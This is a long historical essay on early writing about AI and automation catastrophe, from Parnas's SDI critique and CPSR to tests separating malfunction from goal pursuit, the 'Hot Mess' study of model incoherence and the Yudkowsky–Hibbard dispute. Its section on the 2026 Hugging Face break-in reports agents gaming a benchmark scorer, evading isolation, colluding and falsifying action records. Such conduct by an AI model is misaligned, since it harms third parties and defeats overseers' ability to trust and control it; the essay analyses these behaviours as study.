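In 1983 President Reagan proposed a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). It was meant to start shooting down missiles within about 90 seconds of launch, leaving people almost no time to make decisions. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft, sat on the panel that advised the Pentagon on SDI's computing. He did not object to weapons research in general, but he resigned from the panel on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter. *Communications of the ACM* reprinted the essays that December as part of the work of Neumann's RISKS Forum.

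*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins by explaining why software is less reliable than bridges or amplifiers. Continuous functions describe the behaviour of most traditional engineering products, so a small change in the input causes a small change in the output. Software has too many separate states for engineers to test them all, and a tiny change in the input may lead to entirely different behaviour. Programmers rely on trial and error, and release a program once the rate at which they find new mistakes is tolerable.

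SDI would not have allowed trial and error. Its programmers could not know before the battle what the enemy's warheads and decoys would be like, or which of the system's own computers and sensors would survive the opening minutes. They could not test the whole system under realistic conditions, and they would have no chance to correct it in use, as programmers had done on Navy ships they reached by helicopter. Better methods would not be enough, because they work well only for people who have built something similar before, and nobody had. Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change this.

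In one essay, Parnas discussed artificial intelligence, which some people hoped would solve the problem. He distinguished two meanings of the term. AI-1 is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. What counts as AI-1 changes over time, since people in the Middle Ages thought that arithmetic required intelligence. AI-2 is the rule-based technique behind expert systems.

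He admired some work in AI-1, but found no techniques in it that other good engineers lacked. He considered AI-2 dangerous because the rules that people give are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and developers add another rule whenever they meet a case that the old ones do not cover. The resulting program is hard to predict, and "One never knows when the program will fail." He complained that advocates of expert systems always cited the same success, a program that configured VAX computers, and he had read that it had become a nightmare to maintain. SDI also posed problems that no human expert could solve, such as reliably telling a warhead from a decoy in flight, so there was no skill for a program to copy.

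In notes headed *Computing for SDI* (1985), John McCarthy disagreed with Parnas by name, writing that no law of computer science prevented the verification of even the most complex programs. Harvey Fiala, of the contractor Rockwell International, was even more enthusiastic, and claimed that AI was advanced enough to supply 32 per cent of the software for space applications and SDI. McCarthy was right that Parnas had not proved anything impossible in principle. But Parnas's argument was about whether anyone could be confident that the system would work, and a system that only might work is a poor basis for giving up other defences.

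Still, Parnas mostly predicted that the shield would be useless and nuclear weapons would remain a threat. Borning explained how the software itself might help cause a war. Leaders who trusted the shield might act as if Soviet missiles no longer mattered. The shield might also activate on a false alarm and, because it was likely to be connected to the rest of the nuclear forces, set off further alerts on both sides.

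### What a proof of correctness leaves out

Verification meant proving mathematically that a program is correct, and Smith set out to explain why even a successful proof would not make nuclear systems safe. He worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and taught philosophy at Stanford. He prepared the paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war in Budapest. The symposium was part of a congress of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons, which opened on the day Parnas resigned.

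A proof of this kind compares a program with its specification. Suppose the specification requires two numbers, A and B, whose product is a given number C. A program that always returns 1 and C provably meets it, but a user who enters 14 and wants 2 and 7 will get 1 and 14. If the programmer then rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Smith therefore thought the phrase "proof of correctness" was somewhere between misleading and immoral. The proof establishes that two formal descriptions agree, which he proposed to call relative consistency.

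A program and its specification both rest on a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world that the system deals with. Smith gave the example of traffic lights that changed while a tractor was only halfway across a junction, because the designers' model of traffic included no vehicles that slow. Models have to leave things out to be usable, but the computer acts in the real world, where those things still exist. Logic had a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but Smith said there was no such theory of how models relate to the world. In the moonrise alarm, the model failed to match the world. Smith did not accept simulated battles as a substitute for experience, because designers build the simulations from the same kind of model.

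Part of the case against verification has weakened. Parnas had never seen a proof for a program of even 500 lines, while planners expected SDI to need about ten million. *Software is infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) can now point to successful industrial uses of formal verification. Smith's objection, however, does not depend on the size of the program. As the blogger egdaylight has noted, Leveson later made the same point when she wrote that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

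Smith applied the argument to people as well, because human reasoning also depends on partial models. If it is alarming that a computer might decide within seconds to annihilate Europe, he wrote, it should be just as alarming to give a person the same few seconds. He suggested that negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down. Some would rather build responsibility into the machines, but Smith replied that AI was about as far from this as mosquitoes were from flying to the moon. He added that even a responsible computer would sometimes be wrong, as responsible people are.

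### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Smith's paper gave Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) as his third affiliation. CPSR was a group of computer scientists in Palo Alto that opposed relying on computers in nuclear war. Borning began his research in a university seminar in 1982 and thanked CPSR's members for their help. A later book version of his article presents the analysis as a result of his work with the group.

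Virginia Schaefer wrote *‘Launch On Warning’* as a member of another such group, High Technology Professionals for Peace, and compared an error in the warning system to the failure of a heart pacemaker, multiplied by millions. Cliff Johnson challenged launch on warning in court. He argued that the time available was so short that the president had no chance to decide, so the policy unlawfully handed presidential powers to subordinates and took from Congress its power to declare war. In August 1985, the RISKS Forum published his contribution "Can a Computer Declare War?"

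CPSR's objection to military AI concerned the Strategic Computing Initiative, a five-year, $600 million programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed in 1983. DARPA planned three applications: a robot vehicle for reconnaissance and attack, an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system that would monitor incoming information, generate possible courses of action, send out orders and compare events with its predictions. Some of the equipment was to work under high radiation, which Borning took as a sign that DARPA meant it for nuclear war.

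In CPSR's assessment of the programme, Severo Ornstein, Smith and Lucy Suchman argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act wrongly in situations their designers did not anticipate, and so should not make decisions with devastating consequences. DARPA's director published a reply, and the AI researcher Mark Stefik published a more favourable assessment. Borning sided with CPSR, arguing that a battle-management system built on expert rules would probably give useful answers only in situations for which somebody had written a rule, and that a nuclear war would be full of situations that no rule covered.

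Jon Jacky, whom Borning also thanked, wrote several pieces between 1985 and 1987 against using AI in weapons, including one on SDI for *The Atlantic*. He has since collected them under the title *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*.

### Which hazard it was

Nobody in this dispute doubted that a nuclear war would be a global catastrophe. It is harder to say whether it would have been an AI catastrophe, because the danger came from weapons, software and military plans together.

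One can argue that the hazard was the nuclear weapons and the computer was only a trigger. If missiles had not been ready to launch within minutes, the failed chip of June 1980 would have caused only a few minutes of confusion. A flock of swans could still have contributed to a war even without computers. The proposed remedies also concerned the weapons. Smith wanted to slow them down, and Blair proposed that a country wait 24 hours after an attack before retaliating. More recently, the Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* included a call to take nuclear missiles off prompt-launch status. Ruhl (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications*, likewise calls these technologies threat multipliers, which worsen existing routes to nuclear war.

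This argument excludes too much. If a machine of the kind Yudkowsky feared launched the world's missiles to serve its goal, almost everyone would call the result an AI catastrophe, even though nuclear weapons did the killing and the plan would have failed without them. The involvement of nuclear weapons therefore cannot settle the classification by itself, because what sets them off also matters.

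Another view is that the hazard was software, or computer systems more generally. Borning supports this when he writes that the basic limits on reliability hold whether or not a system uses AI. The moonrise alarm, like Leveson's chemical reactor accident, came from a gap in the specification. Engineers could also reduce the danger by ordinary means, such as adding error checks to the messages from NORAD. But *software* describes the alarms only loosely. The 1979 alarm began with an operator's mistake and the 1980 one with a broken chip. The word fits the Soviet alarm better, because the warning system's designers had not allowed adequately for sunlight on clouds.

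Critics' writing about military plans is better evidence of an AI hazard than Parnas's definition of AI-1. Fiala expected AI in SDI, DARPA was paying for AI to manage battles, and Parnas, Jacky and CPSR explicitly objected to the use of AI. Borning warned that weapons using AI and very fast computers might lead to battles, including nuclear ones, that computers would largely have to control. He published this in a leading computing journal 19 years before Yudkowsky made the sparseness claim. Under the AI-1 definition, a computer that decided whether an attack had begun was AI, at least when it was new, because that decision had once required human judgement. But the definition would cover almost any useful program, and Parnas himself thought its meaning too unstable to be much help.

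This writing is a real but small counterexample if *artificial intelligence* means what computer scientists meant by it in the 1980s, because AI takes up only one of Parnas's eight essays and a few paragraphs of Borning's long article. It is not a counterexample if the term means an optimization process, as it did for Yudkowsky. DARPA's battle-management system is the closest case, because it was meant to generate courses of action and check how they turned out, which is much of what a goal-directed system does. But its critics feared that it would have no suitable rule for the situation, and never suggested that it might pursue a goal against its commanders' wishes.

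Recent writers on military AI mostly treat it as both a trigger for nuclear war and an AI risk. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe six ways that AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons could make escalation more likely. They also note that researchers on global catastrophic risk had previously paid little attention to military AI. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, considers AI in nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk of military AI.

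The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* argues for keeping AI entirely out of nuclear command, because engineers cannot give adequate assurance that it is safe. Parnas objected to rule-based programs in 1985 for much the same reason. If such a system started a war by giving a false warning, it would be reasonable to call this an AI catastrophe, even though the machine had no aim of its own. By that definition, the critics of SDI and Strategic Computing belong in a joint count of early writing on AI catastrophe. The 1979 and 1980 alarms are weaker cases, because they came from a misplaced tape and a faulty chip in systems that hardly anyone at the time called intelligent.

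## How malfunction differs from pursuit of a wrong goal

Malfunction and pursuit of a wrong goal could both end in a global catastrophe, but they cause harm in different ways. Parnas feared that missile-defence software would fail at its task, while Yudkowsky feared that a machine would achieve a goal nobody had meant to give it.

A malfunction is harm that a system causes by not doing what its task requires. A goal-directed system pursues a wrong goal when it works towards an outcome its makers did not want. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island was a malfunction, while a machine that dismantled the solar system to solve the Riemann hypothesis would be pursuing a wrong goal. Many systems fall somewhere between these clear cases, and four tests help to classify them.

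### Four tests

The success test classifies harm by whether the system failed at its task or succeeded at the wrong one. The result depends on what counts as the task. The computer in Leveson's chemical reactor failed at the task its engineers had in mind but carried out the one they had written down. The same is true of any accident caused by an error in the requirements. The test therefore works well for coding errors and broken parts, but it can put Leveson's reactor in the same category as Yudkowsky's machine.

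The resistance test is whether the system works around attempts to stop it. It comes from the argument that a system with a mistaken goal has a reason to prevent its own repair. A system counts as resisting only if it acts differently because somebody is trying to stop it. A runaway chemical reaction can be hard to stop, but it doesn't resist in this sense.

The capability test is whether the danger shrinks or grows as the system gets better at what it does. NORAD's warning system of 1960 would have been safer if it had been better at telling the moon from missiles. A machine with a wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it improves, because it can reach the unwanted outcome sooner and in more ways. Capability here means skill, not physical power, since a stronger beam would make any faulty radiation machine deadlier. The test also needs caution because, as Bainbridge's point about operators'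 lost skills suggests, better automation may produce fewer but worse failures even when no goal is involved.

The consistency test distinguishes malfunction from pursuit of a wrong goal by whether the failures are scattered or all push in one direction. The false missile counts of June 1980 were scattered, which helped the officers doubt them. A system pursuing a wrong goal errs in the same direction across situations, even when it has to use different means.

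### Four machines

Applied to four simple machines, the tests give these answers:

| | Succeeds at the wrong task | Works around attempts to stop it | More dangerous when more capable | Errs in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with the wrong setting | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Radiation machine with a timing fault | No | No | No | Only when the same conditions recur |
| Chess program | Only if nobody wanted it to win | Only on the board | Hardly | Yes |
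| Reward-seeking learner | If the reward is wrong | If that earns reward | Yes | Yes |

Suppose someone sets a greenhouse thermostat to 40 degrees when the plants need 20. It heats the air until the plants die, and runs the heater longer if the gardener opens a window. A more accurate thermostat would hold the greenhouse closer to 40. By three of the four tests, this simple device is pursuing a wrong goal. But it does nothing to stop the gardener from switching it off, because it responds only to temperature.

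The Therac-25, a radiation machine, failed at its task and would have been safer with a better program. Its overdoses looked random until Hager found out how to reproduce them. A fault can be perfectly repeatable without serving any aim, so evidence of a goal has to show the system heading for the same result in different circumstances.

A chess program pursues a goal in the sense that it answers every defence with a new attack, and the easiest way to predict its moves is to assume that it is trying to win. If a father wanted his daughter to have a close game and the program beats her easily, it has succeeded at the wrong task. But it will not try to stop her from closing the laptop, because it considers only moves on the board. Omohundro's imagined chess robot would resist being switched off because it plans in the wider world, where the off switch affects its chance of winning. A stronger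 chess program is hardly more dangerous as long as it still considers only moves on the board.

A reward-seeking learner finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number its makers use to mark success. A warehouse robot that earns a point whenever a scanner reads a parcel may learn to pass one parcel under the scanner all day. If a worker takes the parcel away, the robot fetches another, and a cleverer robot might learn to hide one. It will learn to avoid the worker if avoiding him has earned points, without any separate instinct to resist. A learner can also end up with a wrong aim when the reward is right, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

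Resistance is the most important of the four tests, because Yudkowsky and Omohundro's argument depends on it, and a thermostat can meet the other three.

### Agents and devices

Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a thing will do. People can work from its mechanism, as they do with a falling stone, or treat it as having beliefs and desires, as they do with animals. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this distinction into a calculation. They call a system a device if a rule that turns inputs into outputs describes it better, and an agent if a goal describes it better.

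The calculation needs only a record of what the system observed and did. An observer works out D, the probability of those actions if the system is a device, and G, their probability if it is an agent. If both kinds of system seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

D is a weighted average over all the devices the observer can think of, and G is a weighted average over all the goals. Each agent in the calculation usually takes one of the best actions for its goal but occasionally takes a worse one, and the formula averages over how often that happens.

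Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle could respond only to the cell in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ sets of rules. As an agent, it could have one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon.

In one trial the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The device explanation scored 18.16 and the agent explanation 11.31. These scores are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation. The difference of 6.85 means the observed path is about 940 times (e to the power 6.85) as probable for an agent as for a device. The formula then gives a probability of 940/941, or about 99.9 per cent, that the triangle is an agent.

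When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, it scored 18.01 as a device and 37.48 as an agent, which made its path more than 250 million times as probable if it was a device than if it was an agent. The triangle also counted as a device when it followed the walls, because the rule "turn right at a wall" explained its path much better than a desire to avoid them, which an observer might have assumed. It could still count as an agent when it was inefficient. On one trip to the blue balloon it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, and the goal was still the better explanation.

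The method makes the thermostat a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo has a policy network that proposes moves, and this network can play well by reacting to the position without looking ahead. By contrast with the thermostat, a mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

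Under this account, a missile-warning computer in the older literature would be a device, because a rule connecting sensor signals to alarms explains everything it does, including its false alarms. If DARPA's planned battle manager had worked as intended, it would probably have been closer to AlphaGo.

The answer depends on the observer, as Orseau and colleagues stress. Someone who left the magenta balloon off the list of goals would have found less evidence of an agent. The method is also better at comparing the two explanations than at judging either one. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, both explanations were poor, but the calculation still gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device.

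A rival definition asks whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, also from DeepMind, proposed it in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022) to help researchers model the incentives of AI systems. A post on the same work, *Discovering Agents*, gives the example of a rock that happens to be the ideal size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is not an agent either, because it would go on switching the heater as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so *Discovering Agents* counts the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Most reward-seeking learners are in a similar position, since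 they would change their behaviour only if someone retrained them.

The two definitions can therefore give different results for a network like AlphaGo's, which plays as though it wanted to win but cannot learn new rules by itself. Neither definition measures harm or resistance. They help to decide whether a machine has a goal at all, which needs to be settled before asking whether the goal is dangerous.

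### A list that includes both kinds of failure

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger include both malfunction and pursuit of a wrong goal among several dozen ways AI could cause human extinction or the end of civilisation. This is a stricter standard for what counts as a catastrophe than Bostrom and Cirkovic's.

The table of scenarios has rows ordered by the power of the AI, from the narrow systems of the time, through AI slightly above human level, to a system that rules the Earth or spreads through the galaxy. The columns show which agent is responsible. Some scenarios come from human error, terrorism or reckless risk-taking, and others from an AI's bugs, from goals that do not match human values, or from conflict between several agents. The last two columns are for catastrophes without an agent.

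Turchin and Denkenberger's table lists an accident in critical infrastructure under human error, in the row for narrow AI. In the next row, someone gives a wrong command to an army of robots. The scenarios without an agent include a system that only answers questions and recommends something that looks good but is harmful. The table even includes the absence of AI, in case a catastrophe happens that an AI could have prevented. The "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligent system fixated on an arbitrary goal, is in one cell of the table.

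In Turchin and Denkenberger's table, the human-error column is empty above the level of narrow AI. From the stage at which an AI turns against its makers until it takes over the world, the main entries concern goals that are not aligned with human values. Bugs appear again at the top of the scale, where a system that runs the world might halt. They expect the type of failure to change as AI becomes more capable, which is largely consistent with the capability test.

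At least two people in the field, Turchin and Denkenberger, accept that a catastrophe can happen without a goal-directed machine, and they consider ordinary accidents most relevant to weaker AI. Their list is little evidence of how likely such accidents are, because they wanted it to be as complete as possible and left the probabilities to later work. They also observed that real accidents usually combine mistakes by managers, programmers and operators, although most have one main cause. Choosing a column for a mixed case therefore requires judging which cause was the main one.

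### Do models fail at random or in one direction?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied the consistency test quantitatively to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The title comes from a theory that one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, proposed in a blog post (2023). He argued that people, organisations and machines tend to become less coherent as they become smarter, so AI research is unlikely to produce a superhuman machine that steadily pursues a wrong goal.

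The measurement uses a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a system's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 20. A model that answers 22 four times has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 18, 22, 18 and 22 is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 4. Their total error is the same. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

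The researchers asked the same model each question at least 30 times and compared the answers. The main models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all released in 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results. For software repairs, they recorded which of the project's tests each attempt passed.

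The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained this by dividing the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

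Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did. The researchers took this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

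Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected from statistics. But a system that acts in the world often cannot undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal. If they are right, Perrow and Leveson were writing about the more likely form of AI failure, and it would be odd to leave them out of its history.

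The experiments do not support that much, partly because every task had a correct answer that matched what the researchers wanted. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this limit and split bias into two parts: the model's departure from its training objective, and the objective's departure from what people intended. Greater capability should reduce the first part and the variance, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce the second. They worry that errors from a badly chosen objective would become the main kind of error as models improve. The experiments did not test this danger, which is the one Yudkowsky described.

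Critics also objected to the word "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, points out that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent by this definition. The Therac-25 presents the same problem, because a repeatable fault counts as statistical bias even in a machine without a goal. A model with very little bias or variance can also count as highly incoherent if most of its error is variance. RobertM did not see why this should reassure anyone that such a model would not pursue harmful goals.

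Sohl-Dickstein replied that it would be reassuring, because a goal the model had not been trained to pursue would then be unlikely to stay the same between runs. He made an exception for models trained directly towards a harmful goal. He also said he trusted measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems, which is probably where he and RobertM disagree most. Still, he apologised for parts of the blog post accompanying the paper and revised it. A co-author accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, the work of giving AI the aims its makers intend.

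Other commenters pointed out that some good strategies are random. A poker player who always bluffed in the same situations would lose, so a machine that played perfectly would bluff unpredictably and look incoherent. One reader welcomed the comparison with industrial accidents and recommended STAMP and STPA, Leveson's methods of accident and hazard analysis.

The result on reasoning length also has a weakness. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “hot mess” paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, answers reached through long reasoning would vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model answered them. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* is more sympathetic to the findings but argues that the single measure combines several kinds of failure with different causes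 and remedies.

The paper gives good evidence that 2025 models often failed erratically on long tasks. It gives weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do, and almost none about a system trained towards the wrong objective.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their computer security skills. OpenAI and two outside research organisations published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI.

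OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had faulty benchmark tasks that could not be completed in the permitted way, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

By the success test, this was largely the pursuit of a wrong goal. The agents could not do their task, but they worked skilfully towards a passing score, which OpenAI wanted only as a sign that they had done the task. By the end of the period METR studied, they had not found a general way to fool the scorer. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers.

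There is good evidence that the agents worked around obstacles to their aim, but little about whether they would have resisted being shut down. They got around the barriers between them and broke the rules of the evaluation, and their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the deception was aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people. But most of the agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and when Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, some of them just waited. OpenAI has reported that agents broke into more of its systems after 13 July, but METR did not investigate this.

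METR did not compare stronger and weaker agents, so the capability test requires some inference. An agent with little skill at computer security would have failed an impossible task and harmed nobody. More skill in planning and cooperation also made the incident worse. The agents shared discoveries and divided the work, and METR judged that together they achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have, even over a long run.

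The behaviour was also consistent. Of the 533 agents that METR followed on the message board before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. One agent refused because it considered the attack malicious, according to the *Brief independent investigation*. There was some scatter, as some agents damaged their own runs or got in each other's way, but most of the effort went in one direction for several days. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become more scattered over long tasks. One incident cannot refute that, and they made an exception for badly chosen objectives, which may apply here.

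The agents' goal was less simple than the warehouse robot's. Some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR thought they had a general inclination to help their peers, and an OpenAI researcher said they had been trained to collaborate in some cases. The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour.

The findings are also unusually uncertain. METR had far more material than three people could read, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It found no case of these agents misleading it, but could not rule that out. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information. A commenter on LessWrong criticised these terms as too restrictive for an independent inquiry.

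The incident was much too small to be a global catastrophe, and much of it would have been familiar to Leveson. The benchmark's makers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs could not be broken into by the intended method, and a shared software store let agents see each other's activity. Engineers could have corrected both faults before the evaluation. But while the Therac-25 would have given the same overdose no matter how many people were watching, these agents searched for weaknesses and changed their plans when one approach failed. A safety analysis that listed only known faults would have missed the ones the agents were looking for.

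## The tank classifier and the 2006 dispute over it

Yudkowsky used an automation failure to explain how a superintelligent machine could go wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he describes a program that sorted photographs for the US Army, then a machine that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist whose proposal he was criticising, objected that the two were different kinds of failure.

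### The tank story

In Yudkowsky's version, the Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on 50 of each until it sorted them all correctly, and it then sorted the other 100 correctly too. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

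Holding back half the photographs was sensible, because a network that had only memorised its examples would have failed on the rest. But the test could not reveal the actual fault, because tanks coincided with clouds in both halves.

Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that the story "may be apocryphal" and that he could not find a first-hand report, though he added that such failures are a real concern for people who build neural networks. The blogger Gwern later looked for the source and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the story was probably untrue. Versions of it differ in almost every detail. In some, the tanks stood in sunshine, and Marvin Minsky blamed the way the film was developed. Gwern thinks the story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a talk in the early 1960s. Fredkin recalled suggesting that a tank-spotting network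 had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but Gwern found no evidence that anyone had confirmed this.

The same mistake has certainly happened elsewhere. Gwern quotes Thomas Dietterich, whose team trained a program to recognise 54 classes of insect. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, so the program classified the photographs by the bubbles instead of the insects.

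People who wrote about unreliable automation also knew the tank story. Fernando Pereira of AT&T Bell Laboratories told it in the RISKS Digest (1994), during a discussion of whether a bank could hide unlawful loan refusals inside a neural network. He too suspected that it was folklore. He was concerned with how a developer could test and certify such a program. In 2006, Yudkowsky used the same story to explain how a machine could destroy the world.

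### From tanks to smiling faces

Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways people might fail to build a friendly AI. In a philosophical failure, they choose the wrong target, for example by programming the AI to impose a political system they wrongly expect to make everyone happy. In a technical failure, the code "does not do what you think it does", even though it runs exactly as programmed. He illustrates technical failure with the tank network and then applies the idea to Hibbard's proposal.

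Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, had published "Super-intelligent machines" in *Computer Graphics* in 2001. He wanted to give machines love for humans instead of laws to obey. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then permanently build this learned ability into more complex machines, which would receive a reward when people were happy. Because the paper set out a plan for making superintelligence safe, it is a small exception to the claim that almost nothing had been written, although Yudkowsky thought the plan would end in disaster.

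He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. While the AI was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it could build things molecule by molecule, it could produce far more of what the network classified as smiles by covering the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. The conditions would have changed between training and use, as they did between the researchers' photographs and the Pentagon's.

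Yudkowsky argued that such a clever machine, even if it knew what its makers meant, would care about their intentions only if they had managed to write code that made it do so. His reason was that the code is the AI, so nobody gives the AI its code to check and return if it is wrong.

### Hibbard's objection

Hibbard read a draft of the chapter, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it on public mailing lists between 5 and 15 June 2006. In his first message, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard complained that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network. He also wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a system that recognised human expressions better than humans do and would not be fooled by tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky replied that the problem applied to this kind of learning in general, and that a network the size of a galaxy would have sorted the tank photographs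 in the same way. He had singled out Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and Hibbard had published the idea in a peer-reviewed journal.

On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to decide whether he was describing "a failure of intelligence" or "a failure of friendliness". The tank network was a failure of intelligence. The smiley-face scenario assumed a machine that was very intelligent overall but absurdly stupid in the part that recognised people and their emotions. In a summary, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called these assumptions contradictory because the AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

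Yudkowsky answered that telling two pictures apart is trivial, since any program can check whether two files are identical. He said the important question is which pictures the AI will count as wanted. He gave the example of an AI trained on three smiles labelled as good and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labelled as bad. The categories "human smiles" and "human smiles and smiley faces" both fit these labels. Greater intelligence would not settle which category the trainer meant, because the pictures do not show it.

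A much smaller example shows how many classifications can fit the same labels. Suppose that pictures have only three pixels, each black or white. There are 2³ = 8 possible pictures and 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide them into wanted and unwanted. If a trainer labels four of the pictures, 2⁴ = 16 of these ways still fit every label, and they differ only on the other four pictures. Which one the learner selects depends on its built-in bias, which may not match the trainer's preference.

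Hibbard replied that people agree on categories well enough to understand each other, and that almost everyone agrees a smiley face is not a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with people. In 2004 he had proposed a similar scheme in which one set of processes kept learning to recognise happiness, guided by human agreement, and another learned how to bring it about. Yudkowsky had already objected that this only moved the problem, because the machine might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

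The charge of contradiction fails against Hibbard's 2001 plan, in which a simple machine learns to recognize happiness and engineers then freeze what it has learned while the rest of the system becomes more intelligent. The finished AI could know that a smiley face is not a person and still get its reward from the crude recognizer. By 2004 Hibbard had abandoned fixed recognition because he thought it safer for the machine to keep learning as the world changed.

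Hibbard was more justified in asking for a criticism of his newer ideas. He listed six features of a fair test, including that the machine recognise emotions as accurately as any human and treat death as the greatest possible unhappiness, so that it would have no reason to kill unhappy people. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic and did not work through the list. Yudkowsky had given a reason to doubt the newer plan but had not shown that it would fail.

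Hibbard also wrote, wrongly, that an unintelligent system is not a threat. The warning system that misidentified the moon as missiles was unintelligent, but it was dangerous because officers might have acted on its report.

Neither man persuaded the other, and Yudkowsky kept the example, adding a footnote with links to both sides of the exchange. A later critic called the scenario "The Smiley Tiling Berserker" in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* and said a similar argument relied on a strange definition of intelligence, a complaint close to Hibbard's.

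Yudkowsky reused much of the same material in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a chapter in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. It appeared with a commentary by the philosopher Colin Allen, whose earlier work on machine ethics Yudkowsky had thought too focused on near-term systems. Allen agreed that designers should watch for both philosophical and technical failures, but thought this advice was about as practical as telling an investor to buy low and sell high. He had first heard the tank story more than 25 years earlier and did not find it enlightening.

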